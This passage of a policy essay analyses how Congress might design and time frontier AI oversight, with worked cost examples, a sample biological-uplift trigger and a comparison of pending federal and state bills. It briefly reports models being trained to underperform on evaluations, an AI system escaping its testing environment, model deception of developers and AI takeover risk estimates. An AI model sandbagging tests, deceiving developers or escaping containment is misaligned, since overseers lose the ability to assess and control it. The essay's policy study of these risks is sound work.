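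A drafter should therefore assume that the president can dismiss the agency's head, and should write the bill so that interference is easy to see. The bill can set publication dates in advance, require the agency to send its findings to Congress and the White House at the same time, and give congressional auditors access to the underlying data. Placing the agency in Congress, like the GAO, would make it more independent of the president. But the agency could not then enforce its own reporting requirement, and a new majority could close it, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment.

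### Hiring experts for an agency with few powers

All these limits make the agency less attractive to the experts it needs, so the bill should at least let them choose their own research. They could design better ways to estimate compute, test how much the threshold misses, and publish under their own names without political approval. Because committed staff might choose alarming topics, the bill should require the agency to publish its methods and to let outside researchers with secure access repeat the analysis.

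Congress could also exempt a small number of technical posts from the civil-service pay scale, or let specialists come from industry for two or three years. Temporary staff would know how companies run their data centres, but they might be lenient with a former or future employer. They would need to sell their shares and avoid working on that company's reports. In a field with so few large companies, those conditions would shrink the pool of applicants further.

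## Deciding when a rule is due

If the agency is not allowed to write rules, Congress has to decide when the country needs one. Congress can act too early or too late, so any test of whether a rule is premature has to count the harm from both mistakes.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty of timing regulation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a new technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

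Collingridge thought control was possible, but Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma often neglect his remedies. He advised governments to keep several options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He had technologies such as nuclear power in mind, but the advice applies equally to rules, because a rule that Congress can easily repeal is less risky than one it can't.

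Governments have also done better than the dilemma suggests. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, notes that a new machine often causes harm in a familiar way, such as emitting a known pollutant, so regulators need not wait to learn what the danger is. Controls usually came late but caught up, which was good enough where the damage was not sudden or permanent. AI is a harder case because it is among the technologies Parson lists as too loosely defined to regulate neatly, since their harms depend on how people use them. He would accept early controls on weak evidence if officials could later loosen or tighten them, though he concedes that this would move some power from elected politicians to technical experts.

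### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), helped found a way of putting a value on delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it using the example of a forest that a government can preserve or turn into farmland. Once the forest is cleared, nobody can restore it.

Suppose preserving the forest permanently yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not, while preserving it for now and farming it later yields 140 either way. At even odds, a commitment to permanent preservation is worth 190 on average. A government that waits, learns the forest's value and then chooses gets either 320 or 140, an average of 230. The extra 40 comes from being able to use the information. Economists call this gain over the best immediate commitment quasi-option value.

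Waiting has this value only if the government will learn something in the meantime, and it can also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes that in climate policy, a government that acts early may spend money it cannot recover, while one that waits may allow warming it cannot undo. AI policy has the same two risks, since an early rule may never be repealed and a delay may allow an irreversible disaster.

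### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs 1 unit a year and prevents 10 units of harm a year if a suspected risk is real. In two years, the agency's monitoring will show whether the risk is real. Congress can adopt the rule now or wait for the answer.

- If the risk is real, acting now prevents harm of 20 over the two years and costs 2, so it saves 18. After that Congress has the rule either way.
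- If the risk is not real, acting now wastes 2 during the two years. The rule may then survive the good news. If its stickiness is 0.8, it has an 80% chance of lasting ten more years, which wastes another 8 on average and brings the total to 10.

If *p* is the probability that the risk is real, acting now is worthwhile when 18*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 10/28 (about 36%). If Congress could always repeal an unneeded rule on time, the waste would be 2 instead of 10, and the threshold would fall to 10%.

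Suppose a real risk would also cause an irreversible loss of 100 during the wait. Acting now would then prevent a loss of 118 instead of 18, and it would be worthwhile if the probability that the risk is real were above about 8%, even with the sticky rule. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

| Assumptions | Act now if the chance of real risk is above |
|---|---|
| No stickiness | 10% |
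| Stickiness of 0.8 | 36% |
| Stickiness of 0.2 | 18% |
| Stickiness of 0.8, and monitoring takes five years | 22% |
| Stickiness of 0.8, and Congress takes three more years to act on the evidence | 18% |
| Stickiness of 0.8, and an irreversible loss of 100 during the wait | 8% |

By this test, a rule is premature if Congress adopts it when the chance of real risk is below the relevant threshold, whether or not the risk later proves real. A rule that Congress adopts at a 40% chance passes the basic test, even though six in ten such rules will prove unnecessary.

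The table also gives people who fear premature rules a reason to make rules easier to repeal. If they can cut stickiness from 0.8 to 0.2, Congress can reasonably act on weaker evidence and will waste less when it is wrong.

### What the model leaves out

In the example, the evidence arrives after two years whatever Congress does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption. In practice, a rule can change what people learn. Requiring safety tests may settle sooner whether large models are dangerous, whereas banning their training would prevent anyone from finding out.

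Monitoring may also never give a clear answer. If officials will know no more in ten years than they do now, waiting gains nothing, and the rule is worth having whenever the chance exceeds 10%.

The example assumes the rule works perfectly. If the rule prevented only half of the yearly harm, the basic figure would rise from 36% to 56%. The size of the harm matters even more. If the harm were 30 a year, the figure would fall to 15%, and if it were 3 a year, the figure would rise to 71%. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Congress may likewise gain more from better estimates of harm than from a more refined theory of delay.

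Someone also has to estimate *p*. The agency's staff may lean towards a high figure and the companies' experts towards a low one. Using the model cannot remove this disagreement, but it can make both sides state which number they dispute.

### Building capacity while holding off on rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI make a detailed case for waiting in *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026. They start from four assumptions:

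1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with so much military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the ability to oversee it well.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on reporting duties, testing, security and expert staff. They regard wasted public money as minor compared with the stakes.

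In the worked example, this preparation shortens the delay between the evidence and the rule. If Congress would need three extra years to act, it should adopt the rule now if the chance of real risk is above 18%. If preparation removed that delay, Congress could wait until the chance reached 36%. Opponents of early rules therefore also have a reason to want a competent agency.

The obvious objection is that officials who hold a power may imagine problems that call for it, or "hallucinate nails", as Winter and Bullock put it. They reply that reporting duties and expert staff leave little room for abuse, and that Congress and the White House can restrain overzealous regulators. Clark supports their recommendations in *Import AI 456* but doubts that the risk of abuse is so small, because a motivated government can make a mild power much more forceful than its drafters imagined. The appeal to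 political oversight is also weak, because the White House led the move to restrict AI models in 2026 and so would have done little to restrain regulators.

Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of abuse. Bullock (2026) also admits that he cannot promise nobody will abuse the new powers. But he argues that if the public suddenly demanded regulation, companies might benefit from having a capable government, since an ignorant one would regulate badly. Congress often legislates soon after a disaster, which gives his argument some support.

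The essay says less about when to stop waiting. A reader of Bullock's article commented that building the capacity to act is easier than deciding when to use it. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate if it "becomes clear" that they need to. That standard is reasonable for harms a government can repair. But if waiting could cause an irreversible loss, the example justifies a rule at 8%, long before the need for one is clear.

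### Binding limits now, or no new body

The AI Futures Project thinks such a loss is likely enough to prepare for binding limits immediately. In August 2026, after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow the frontier deliberately, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four tentative options for the US government:

- Temporarily stop companies from improving their most capable models, for instance by making them use all their compute to serve customers.
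- Require them to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- Let them use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Limit the risk each company may create, as estimated by outside assessors, to a level such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

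The team agrees that strict limits should begin around the time of the "Automated Coder", the point at which companies would rather lay off all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be worthwhile now, but all favour starting a moderate trial now, such as a requirement to use 5% to 20% of compute for safety research.

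Their best argument against waiting for a milestone is that the government might miss it. By the time everyone agreed that AI had reached the Automated Coder stage, it might already have passed a more dangerous one, or politicians might have changed their minds. A trial would also teach officials how to enforce a stricter limit.

However, these limits would cost far more than the rule in the worked example. If that rule cost 10 a year instead of 1, and the irreversible loss were still 100, acting now would require a 50% chance that the risk is real. Acting on a lower chance would require a much larger loss, which the AI Futures Project believes is at stake. In an illustration that it calls highly uncertain, AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. It therefore disagrees with Winter and Bullock mostly about the size and timing of the loss, not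 about whether information is valuable.

A limit in one country might also gain little time. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American development stopped, though it thinks a well-used year would reduce the risk substantially. It also concedes that the fourth option, which it considers the best if implemented well, would be the easiest for a hostile government to abuse. Officials could pressure assessors to call a disfavoured company dangerous, whereas a fixed share of compute would apply to everyone.

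Other writers doubt that AI needs a new agency. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* argues that fraud, negligence and coercion are wrong with or without AI, so no new all-purpose apparatus is necessary. Its main concern is that government will use AI to monitor and manage people, and that once officials have this ability, the pressure to use it will be immense. A registry of chip owners would give officials little of that ability, as long as it doesn't record what anyone computes.

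Existing law works best where a court can identify who caused a harm and make them pay. It offers little protection against a loss larger than the responsible company's assets. Qureshi (2024), in *Compounding Intelligence*, argued that monitoring, better testing and a more resilient society were enough. He thought attempts to curb AI would fail because cheaper computing would eventually let a university laboratory train a human-level system. If he is right, a rule on large companies would prevent less harm, and Congress should demand stronger evidence before adopting it.

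### Europe's postponed deadline

The simplest way to decide when a rule begins is to put a date in the law. The European Union did this in its 2024 AI Act, which imposes duties on makers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Many of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. Companies would rely on technical standards to turn the law's broad requirements into specific procedures, but the standards were not ready.

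In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties start once standards and guidance were ready, with final dates in case they took too long. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead to make the law more predictable, a European Parliament spokesperson told Out-Law. The duties for stand-alone systems were delayed by sixteen months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and toys will start on 2 August 2028. According to National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

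The European Commission says the new dates will help ensure that standards exist before the duties apply, but the dates cannot guarantee it. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the standards bodies were still working on the standards when lawmakers approved the delay. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to decide again whether to delay the duties.

Lawmakers postponed the duties because standards were missing, not because AI had turned out to be safer, so the delay does not prove that the duties were premature. A government can have good evidence of a risk before anyone knows how to comply with a rule against it. A drafter should therefore check both the evidence of danger and whether companies can comply. The Commission's abandoned plan handled the second check well. It combined a condition with a final date, so slow standards work could not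 have delayed the duties indefinitely.

### Triggers and required votes

A trigger is a condition that lawmakers write down in advance. Once someone finds that it has been met, it allows or requires a move to rules. *Radical Optionality* recommends such conditional rules, which it calls if-then commitments. They let people agree on what would change their minds before they know whom the answer will favour.

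The Supreme Court has accepted this device since at least *Field v. Clark* (1892), which upheld a law telling the president to impose certain tariffs once he found that other countries were treating American goods unfairly. But Congress has to choose carefully who makes the finding. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the court struck down part of a budget law because it gave the power to determine automatic spending cuts to the head of the GAO, whom Congress could remove. An agency inside Congress therefore cannot set off a binding rule by itself. An executive agency could, but it would have a weaker claim to independence from the president.

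Both problems are smaller if the finding only requires Congress to vote. The vote also makes elected politicians responsible for the rule. Congress cannot let one chamber alone approve or block an agency's decision, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that such action needs passage by both chambers and either the president's signature or a veto override.

Congress may ignore a duty to vote. A 1976 law requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider ending each national emergency that a president has declared, but for more than forty years neither held a vote. The process that Congress used to close military bases between 1988 and 2005 is a better model. An independent commission drew up a list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list within a set time, which it never did.

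The base closures worked because they went ahead unless Congress stopped them. For AI, the drafter has to choose what happens to a rule if Congress does nothing. If the rule takes effect unless Congress blocks it, deadlock won't stop it, so this arrangement suits a risk of irreversible loss. Requiring approval means that deadlock will stop the rule, which is better suited to harms that the country can repair later.

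### Whether sunset clauses work

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states soon copied it. Roughly a third of them later repealed or suspended their laws, in part because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Texas has kept its system and abolished about 40 agencies outright since the late 1970s. Most agencies survive their reviews, often with changes.

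Federal experience is mixed too.

| Law | What happened when it was due to expire |
|---|---|
| Independent prosecutors for senior officials, 1978 | Congress renewed it several times, then let it end in 1999 after both parties had come to dislike it |
| Ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, 1994 | It expired in 2004, while researchers were still unsure of its effects |
| Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006 |
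| Security rules for chemical plants, 2007 | They lapsed in 2023 after one senator blocked a renewal that the House had passed almost unanimously |
| Protection for companies that share information about cyberattacks, 2015 | It lapsed for about six weeks during the 2025 government shutdown |

These examples show that legislatures don't always renew laws, and that a law can end for reasons that have little to do with evidence, but they don't give a success rate. Only the prosecutor law clearly ended because politicians had learned from how it worked. The 2025 lapse is a particular warning for a monitoring bill, since the law that lapsed concerned information and had broad support.

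A deadline can still force a useful debate. One of the two surveillance powers that Congress did not make permanent was the basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, the approaching deadline in 2015 helped its critics end it.

Deadlines also give leverage to people with other aims. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas held up a bill that would have kept the state's medical licensing board from expiring, to force a special session on unrelated laws. In Idaho, state regulations expire every year unless the legislature renews them. In 2019 it adjourned without doing so, which let the governor decide which regulations to bring back.

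The worked example can help decide where a sunset clause belongs. Suppose the clause cuts a rule's stickiness from 0.8 to 0.2 but gives a needed rule a 20% chance of lapsing for two years. The clause saves 6 if the risk is not real and loses 3.6 if it is, so it is worth having if the chance that the risk is real is below about 63%. If a lapse could also bring the irreversible loss of 100, that threshold falls to about 20%. Sunset clauses therefore suit rules against moderate harms better than rules against catastrophes.

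A drafter can reduce the danger by letting a rule continue for six months if outside reviewers confirm that the evidence still meets the trigger. Unlike FinCEN, which renews its own temporary orders, the agency should never renew its own powers. Its basic reporting duty should last longer than any rule, perhaps seven years, because a gap in the figures would make trends hard to recognise.

### Outside reviewers

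Independent scientists can catch a mistaken finding before Congress acts on it, as Roosevelt's board did when it rejected the case against sodium benzoate. A permanent committee of outside experts now provides a similar check on air-quality standards by advising the EPA. The agency must review the standards every five years but often finishes late.

Politicians can weaken the check by changing the reviewers. Administrations of both parties have dismissed members of the air-quality committee. In 2018 the EPA also disbanded a specialist panel on fine particles such as soot, but its former members met the next year and published their advice, which they could do because much of the science was public. Most of a compute-monitoring agency's data would be confidential, so dismissed reviewers could not easily do the same. Fixed, overlapping terms would help, as would letting several bodies, such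 as the national science academies and the GAO, each choose some members.

### A sample trigger and how people could game it

The following trigger concerns the specific fear that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The agency would need explicit power to obtain the models, because a duty to report facts would not give it that power.

1. Every year an outside laboratory recruits volunteers with no training in biology. They attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills to the dangerous ones. Half of them, chosen at random, use the most capable model with its safeguards switched off. The others use only ordinary internet search.
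2. If the volunteers with the model complete at least twice as many tasks, and chance is an unlikely explanation, a second laboratory repeats the trial with new tasks.
3. If the second trial gives the same result, the outside reviewers have 30 days to publish their view of both.
4. Congress then has 60 days to vote, without amendments, on a rule already printed in the law. The rule would require developers of such models to keep certain safeguards on and protect the models from theft.
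5. The rule expires after three years unless Congress renews it, and the laboratories publish a new trial six months before that date.
6. If eighteen months pass without a valid trial, Congress has to vote anyway.

A developer could train its model to do badly on anything that resembles the test. The AI Futures Project expects the same trick in tests of AI research ability. It suggests giving the model extra training on the test tasks, which should reveal a hidden skill, and having AI auditors search the developer's work for signs of the deception. A developer could also keep its best model for internal use and submit a weaker one. The agency's compute records would help detect this, because they would show a very large training run with no matching model.

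Officials who wanted a rule could keep testing until a trial raised an alarm. Suppose each trial of a harmless model has a 5% chance of a false alarm. In twenty trials, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. If a second trial has to confirm each alarm, the chance falls to about 5%. The law should also require the laboratories to register every trial in advance and publish all the results, so that nobody can hide the negative ones.

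Whoever defines a trigger's terms can change when it is met. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because statutes go out of date. They cite a Californian bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its leading system. This is a good argument for letting the agency choose which models to test, but if it could also redefine "twice as many tasks", it would control when Congress had to vote. The law could fix the required result and let the reviewers update the tasks.

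Politicians have gamed triggers too. A 1985 law imposed automatic spending cuts if the forecast federal deficit exceeded a yearly target. The White House and Congress met some targets on paper by using optimistic forecasts and moving payments between years. They relaxed the targets in 1987 and abandoned the system in 1990. The sample trigger would be harder to evade through accounting, but Congress could still repeal it the week before a vote.

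Even a trial run honestly could mislead. Harmless tasks may be easier than the real ones, and a small trial may miss an effect that a larger one would find. Developers could also release a better model before the results came out. The trigger would therefore supplement other warnings, and Congress should remain free to act without it.

### Signs of drift and signs of passivity

Congress can also watch the agency itself. The table lists measures that congressional auditors could publish every year.

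| What to measure | Sign of drift | Sign of passivity |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to companies | More questions each year without a new law | The same questions after developers have changed how they build models |
| Reports that staff actually read | Collection grows while the share that staff read falls | Staff leave large discrepancies unexplained for months |
| Voluntary guidance | Companies say they cannot safely ignore it | The agency has found repeated problems but has issued no advice |
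| Penalties | Many fines for trivial mistakes | Many late or missing reports and almost no fines |
| Warnings | Far fewer come true than the agency predicted | Serious incidents occur that it had considered very unlikely |
| Staff | Lawyers and press officers increase faster than analysts | Technical posts stay empty and reports come out late |

The agency has to put numbers on its warnings to make them testable. If it gives twenty events a 10% chance each of happening within a year, about two should happen. If none happen, year after year, its staff are probably exaggerating, and if six happen, they are probably too complacent. Rare disasters provide too few cases to check forecasts this way, so the agency should also forecast smaller events, such as the size of the next large training run or the date when a model will pass a particular test.

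None of these signs is enough alone. A longer questionnaire may be a sensible response to new training methods, and an agency may issue few fines because companies obey the law. Auditors should look for several signs that point the same way and ask the agency to explain them in public. They should not count every false alarm as a failure. If an irreversible loss is worth acting on when its chance is only 8%, about eleven out of twelve warnings at that level will be false alarms.

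## Testing the bills now on the table

Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI to consider. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models, and each would let the government block a dangerous one. None would create an agency that only gathers information. Some people feared that a monitoring agency would slowly turn into a regulator, but Congress may skip the monitoring stage and create a regulator from the start.

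Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), so a strict bill would need either his signature or many Republican votes to override a veto.

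### The four drafts

The FRONTIER Act began in June 2026 as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In that draft, the federal testing centre would have written voluntary guidelines and licensed outside auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Seven weeks later, the two sponsors introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. It instructs a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write binding minimum requirements for companies' safety plans. Legislators had thus given the office rule-making power before it existed.

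Rep. Lori Trahan's office quotes co-sponsor Erin Houchin as saying that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. The 74-page text must have been nearly finished by then, so the incident probably affected the bill's reception more than its contents. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking.

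Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Despite its name, it is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations testing the models. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports his argument that profit and competition punish any company that slows down for safety alone.

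The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models improved or the inputs used to develop them. Compute is one of those inputs, so the body that tests models could end up capping the compute used in training runs.

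Anthropic's draft is the most cautious about government power. Politico published it in October after the company circulated it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that this might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. He may be right, since Commerce did not go to court before its June order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. But the lack of court involvement was also one of that order's main faults.

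The table compares the four drafts. The FRONTIER entries describe the July text unless they mention the revision. A dash marks a point that neither Hashim and colleagues nor The Next Web discusses.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the office collects | Safety plans, incident reports, risk summaries, owners' names and auditors' reports | Results of independent evaluations | Results of its own tests inside companies | — |
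| First rules | Minimum requirements for safety plans, and licensing of auditors | An evaluation system for advanced models | Safety standards for models, mostly after 18 months | — |
| License or block models? | Block in an emergency | Both | Block | Block, through a court |
| Evidence needed | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but less for the first 45 days | — | Unacceptable danger | Imminent catastrophic risk |
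| Who can stop it | A federal court, once an order is final | — | — | The court that hears the case |
| What expires | Emergency orders, but not the Act | — | — | — |
| Stronger state laws | July text overrides some, revision does not | Survive | Survive | Some lose force |

FRONTIER and SAFE would both give the government its strongest power before it received most of the information the bills would provide. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. FRONTIER's emergency power would begin on the day the bill became law, but companies would have up to a year to publish their safety plans. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could happen at any moment would want this sequence, but officials would have to make the first emergency decisions with whatever information they had at the time.

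A fifth bill comes much closer to monitoring alone. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the testing centre track how much AI research AI systems do by themselves. Evaluators could request companies' own estimates of how much work went unreviewed. But participation would remain voluntary, so a company with worrying figures could decline to take part.

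### What sponsors, developers and critics say

The most heated argument over the early drafts was about whether federal law should preempt state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, though not on using them, for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework so far but judged that this clause made it harmful overall. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

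The July text was narrower, covering only safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praised it for generally leaving regulation of AI use to the states. But the new clause had no expiry date, so a weak federal law could have blocked stronger state laws indefinitely.

Supporters of outside auditors argue that auditors can adapt faster than a rulebook. In statements that Capitol Releases collected, Andrew Freedman of Fathom warned against writing rules and "freezing them in place", and called for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for results. Commenting on a similar plan from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that, with only about five frontier companies to test, government testers might be faster and more independent than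 a private industry built from scratch. It also notes that a testing requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff to keep up with releases.

The objection is strong, because five customers can hardly support a competitive market, and an auditor that lost one of them could lose a large share of its income. But government testers can be weakened too, as the existing centre was when it lost staff and some of its independence.

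On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that goes well beyond his company's leaked draft. It would place independent evaluators inside companies and let the government block unsafe models. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar found this insufficient. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. His outline is a blog post, so it commits Anthropic to less than a bill would.

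### The state laws

California tried the stricter approach first with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safeguards and outside audits, forbidden the release of unreasonably dangerous models and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability.

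California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents. The state can fine a company that breaks its own plan, so the company writes most of the rules that bind it. The state's Department of Technology has to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. That arrangement is a good model for a monitoring agency, because officials can point out that a threshold is out of date but can't expand their own authority.

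New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Staff there will know how to supervise large companies, but they may be quicker than statisticians to see a problem as something to regulate.

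Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes them as checks on compliance.

Duties therefore grew from publishing and reporting to auditing within a year, but legislatures added each new duty, not agencies stretching their powers. The state laws also influenced Congress. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June federal draft, unlike the state laws, did not count a model's deception of its developer as a critical incident; the July text added it. Stricter proposals have done less well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the state laws that passed were modest and close to what companies already did.

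### Does a start date avoid drift?

Illinois lawmakers wrote the next step, audits, into the law, so no official can choose when they begin. But the law sets a date rather than a condition, and the audits will start regardless of what companies' reports show in 2027.

The earlier worked example can show when this makes sense. In that example, a rule costs 1 a year and prevents 10 of harm a year if the risk is real, and two years of monitoring show whether it is. Suppose lawmakers would need three more years to pass a rule after seeing the evidence. They can adopt the rule now, wait for the evidence, or pass a law today under which the rule starts in two years.

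Compared with waiting, the scheduled rule avoids the three-year delay, which saves 27 if the risk is real. If the risk is not real, the rule wastes 8 on average, assuming it has an 80% chance of surviving for ten years anyway. Under these assumptions a schedule is never the best choice, and the choice between waiting and acting immediately still depends on the earlier threshold of about 18%.

The result changes if lawmakers find it easier to cancel a rule that has not started. Suppose the chance that an unneeded rule survives falls to 20% before it takes effect but stays at 80% once it is in force. The schedule is then the best choice when the chance of real risk is between about 7% and 31%. This assumption is plausible because, before a rule starts, companies have not yet paid to comply and fewer people's jobs depend on it. European lawmakers postponed their AI Act duties days before they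 were due to start, though they did so because standards were missing.

A delayed start date also makes sense when a rule can't work yet. Illinois needs agreed audit methods and auditors who understand frontier AI, so starting immediately would achieve little. The audits are cheap compared with what large developers spend, and they produce information, so Illinois probably hasn't fixed a rule too early. The greater danger is that good methods still won't exist in 2028 and companies will pay for audits that reveal little. The legislature could reduce that danger by requiring a public report in 2027 on whether the methods are ready.

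### Marking up the FRONTIER Act

The July text of FRONTIER is detailed enough to mark up clause by clause. Trahan's revision has replaced it, but anyone who writes a successor will face the same problems.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions, yet requires the new office to issue several sets of rules within 180 days. The bill provides no money beyond registration fees and no special pay for experts. FinCEN and the Interior Department were slow to write the rules Congress asked for, so this office would probably miss its deadline, and rushing the rules to meet it could be worse.

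The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to damage above $1 billion, in certain ways such as a cyberattack. It defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The word "imminent" therefore does little to restrict the emergency power, because a risk can be present even if the harm could be years away.

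Another definition may be too lenient. Under it, safety measures are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion could pass despite a 10% chance of causing a $4 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $400 billion.

**Rules and thresholds.** The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the rule-making authority as narrow. The list of subjects is fairly short, but the regulating office could also make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the auditing system. The FTC's history shows how broadly an agency can interpret a clause like that.

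The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its toughest duties apply only to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spent $20 billion but had no revenue would be exempt from these duties. The office may raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even to cover a dangerous model that needed less compute.

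The bill would require large developers to publish safety plans, hire auditors to check that they follow those plans, and summarise the risks from internal use every three months. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as mainly about visibility, but criticises it for lacking whistleblower protections.

The bill's largest gap for a compute-monitoring agency is that it doesn't require anyone to report compute. It uses compute to decide which models it covers, but it creates no register of chips, places no duty on cloud providers and includes no requirement to state the size of a training run. A developer could stop just short of 10²⁶ operations, or falsely claim to have done so, and the office would have no figures to check.

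The bill also does little to encourage candour. Any state attorney general who opts in would receive the incident reports and could sue over breaches of the reporting duties, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

**Auditors.** The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures were good enough. This duty starts up to a year after the office licenses the first organisation able to do the work. The delay gives auditors time to prepare, but there is no date by which the duty must start, so an Under Secretary could prevent the assessments by licensing nobody.

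Auditors would have incentives to be both too strict and too lenient. The office would have to revoke an auditor's licence if a model the auditor had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the auditor had identified the problem and proposed an adequate remedy. Auditors would face no comparable penalty for a false alarm. But the developer would choose and pay the auditor, which encourages leniency.

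**Emergency orders.** The U.S. House of Representatives' July text sets out this procedure:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order restricting a model. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer whom the Secretary chooses, holds it, and a decision is due within 30 days of the request.
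3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary has to issue a final order with written findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.
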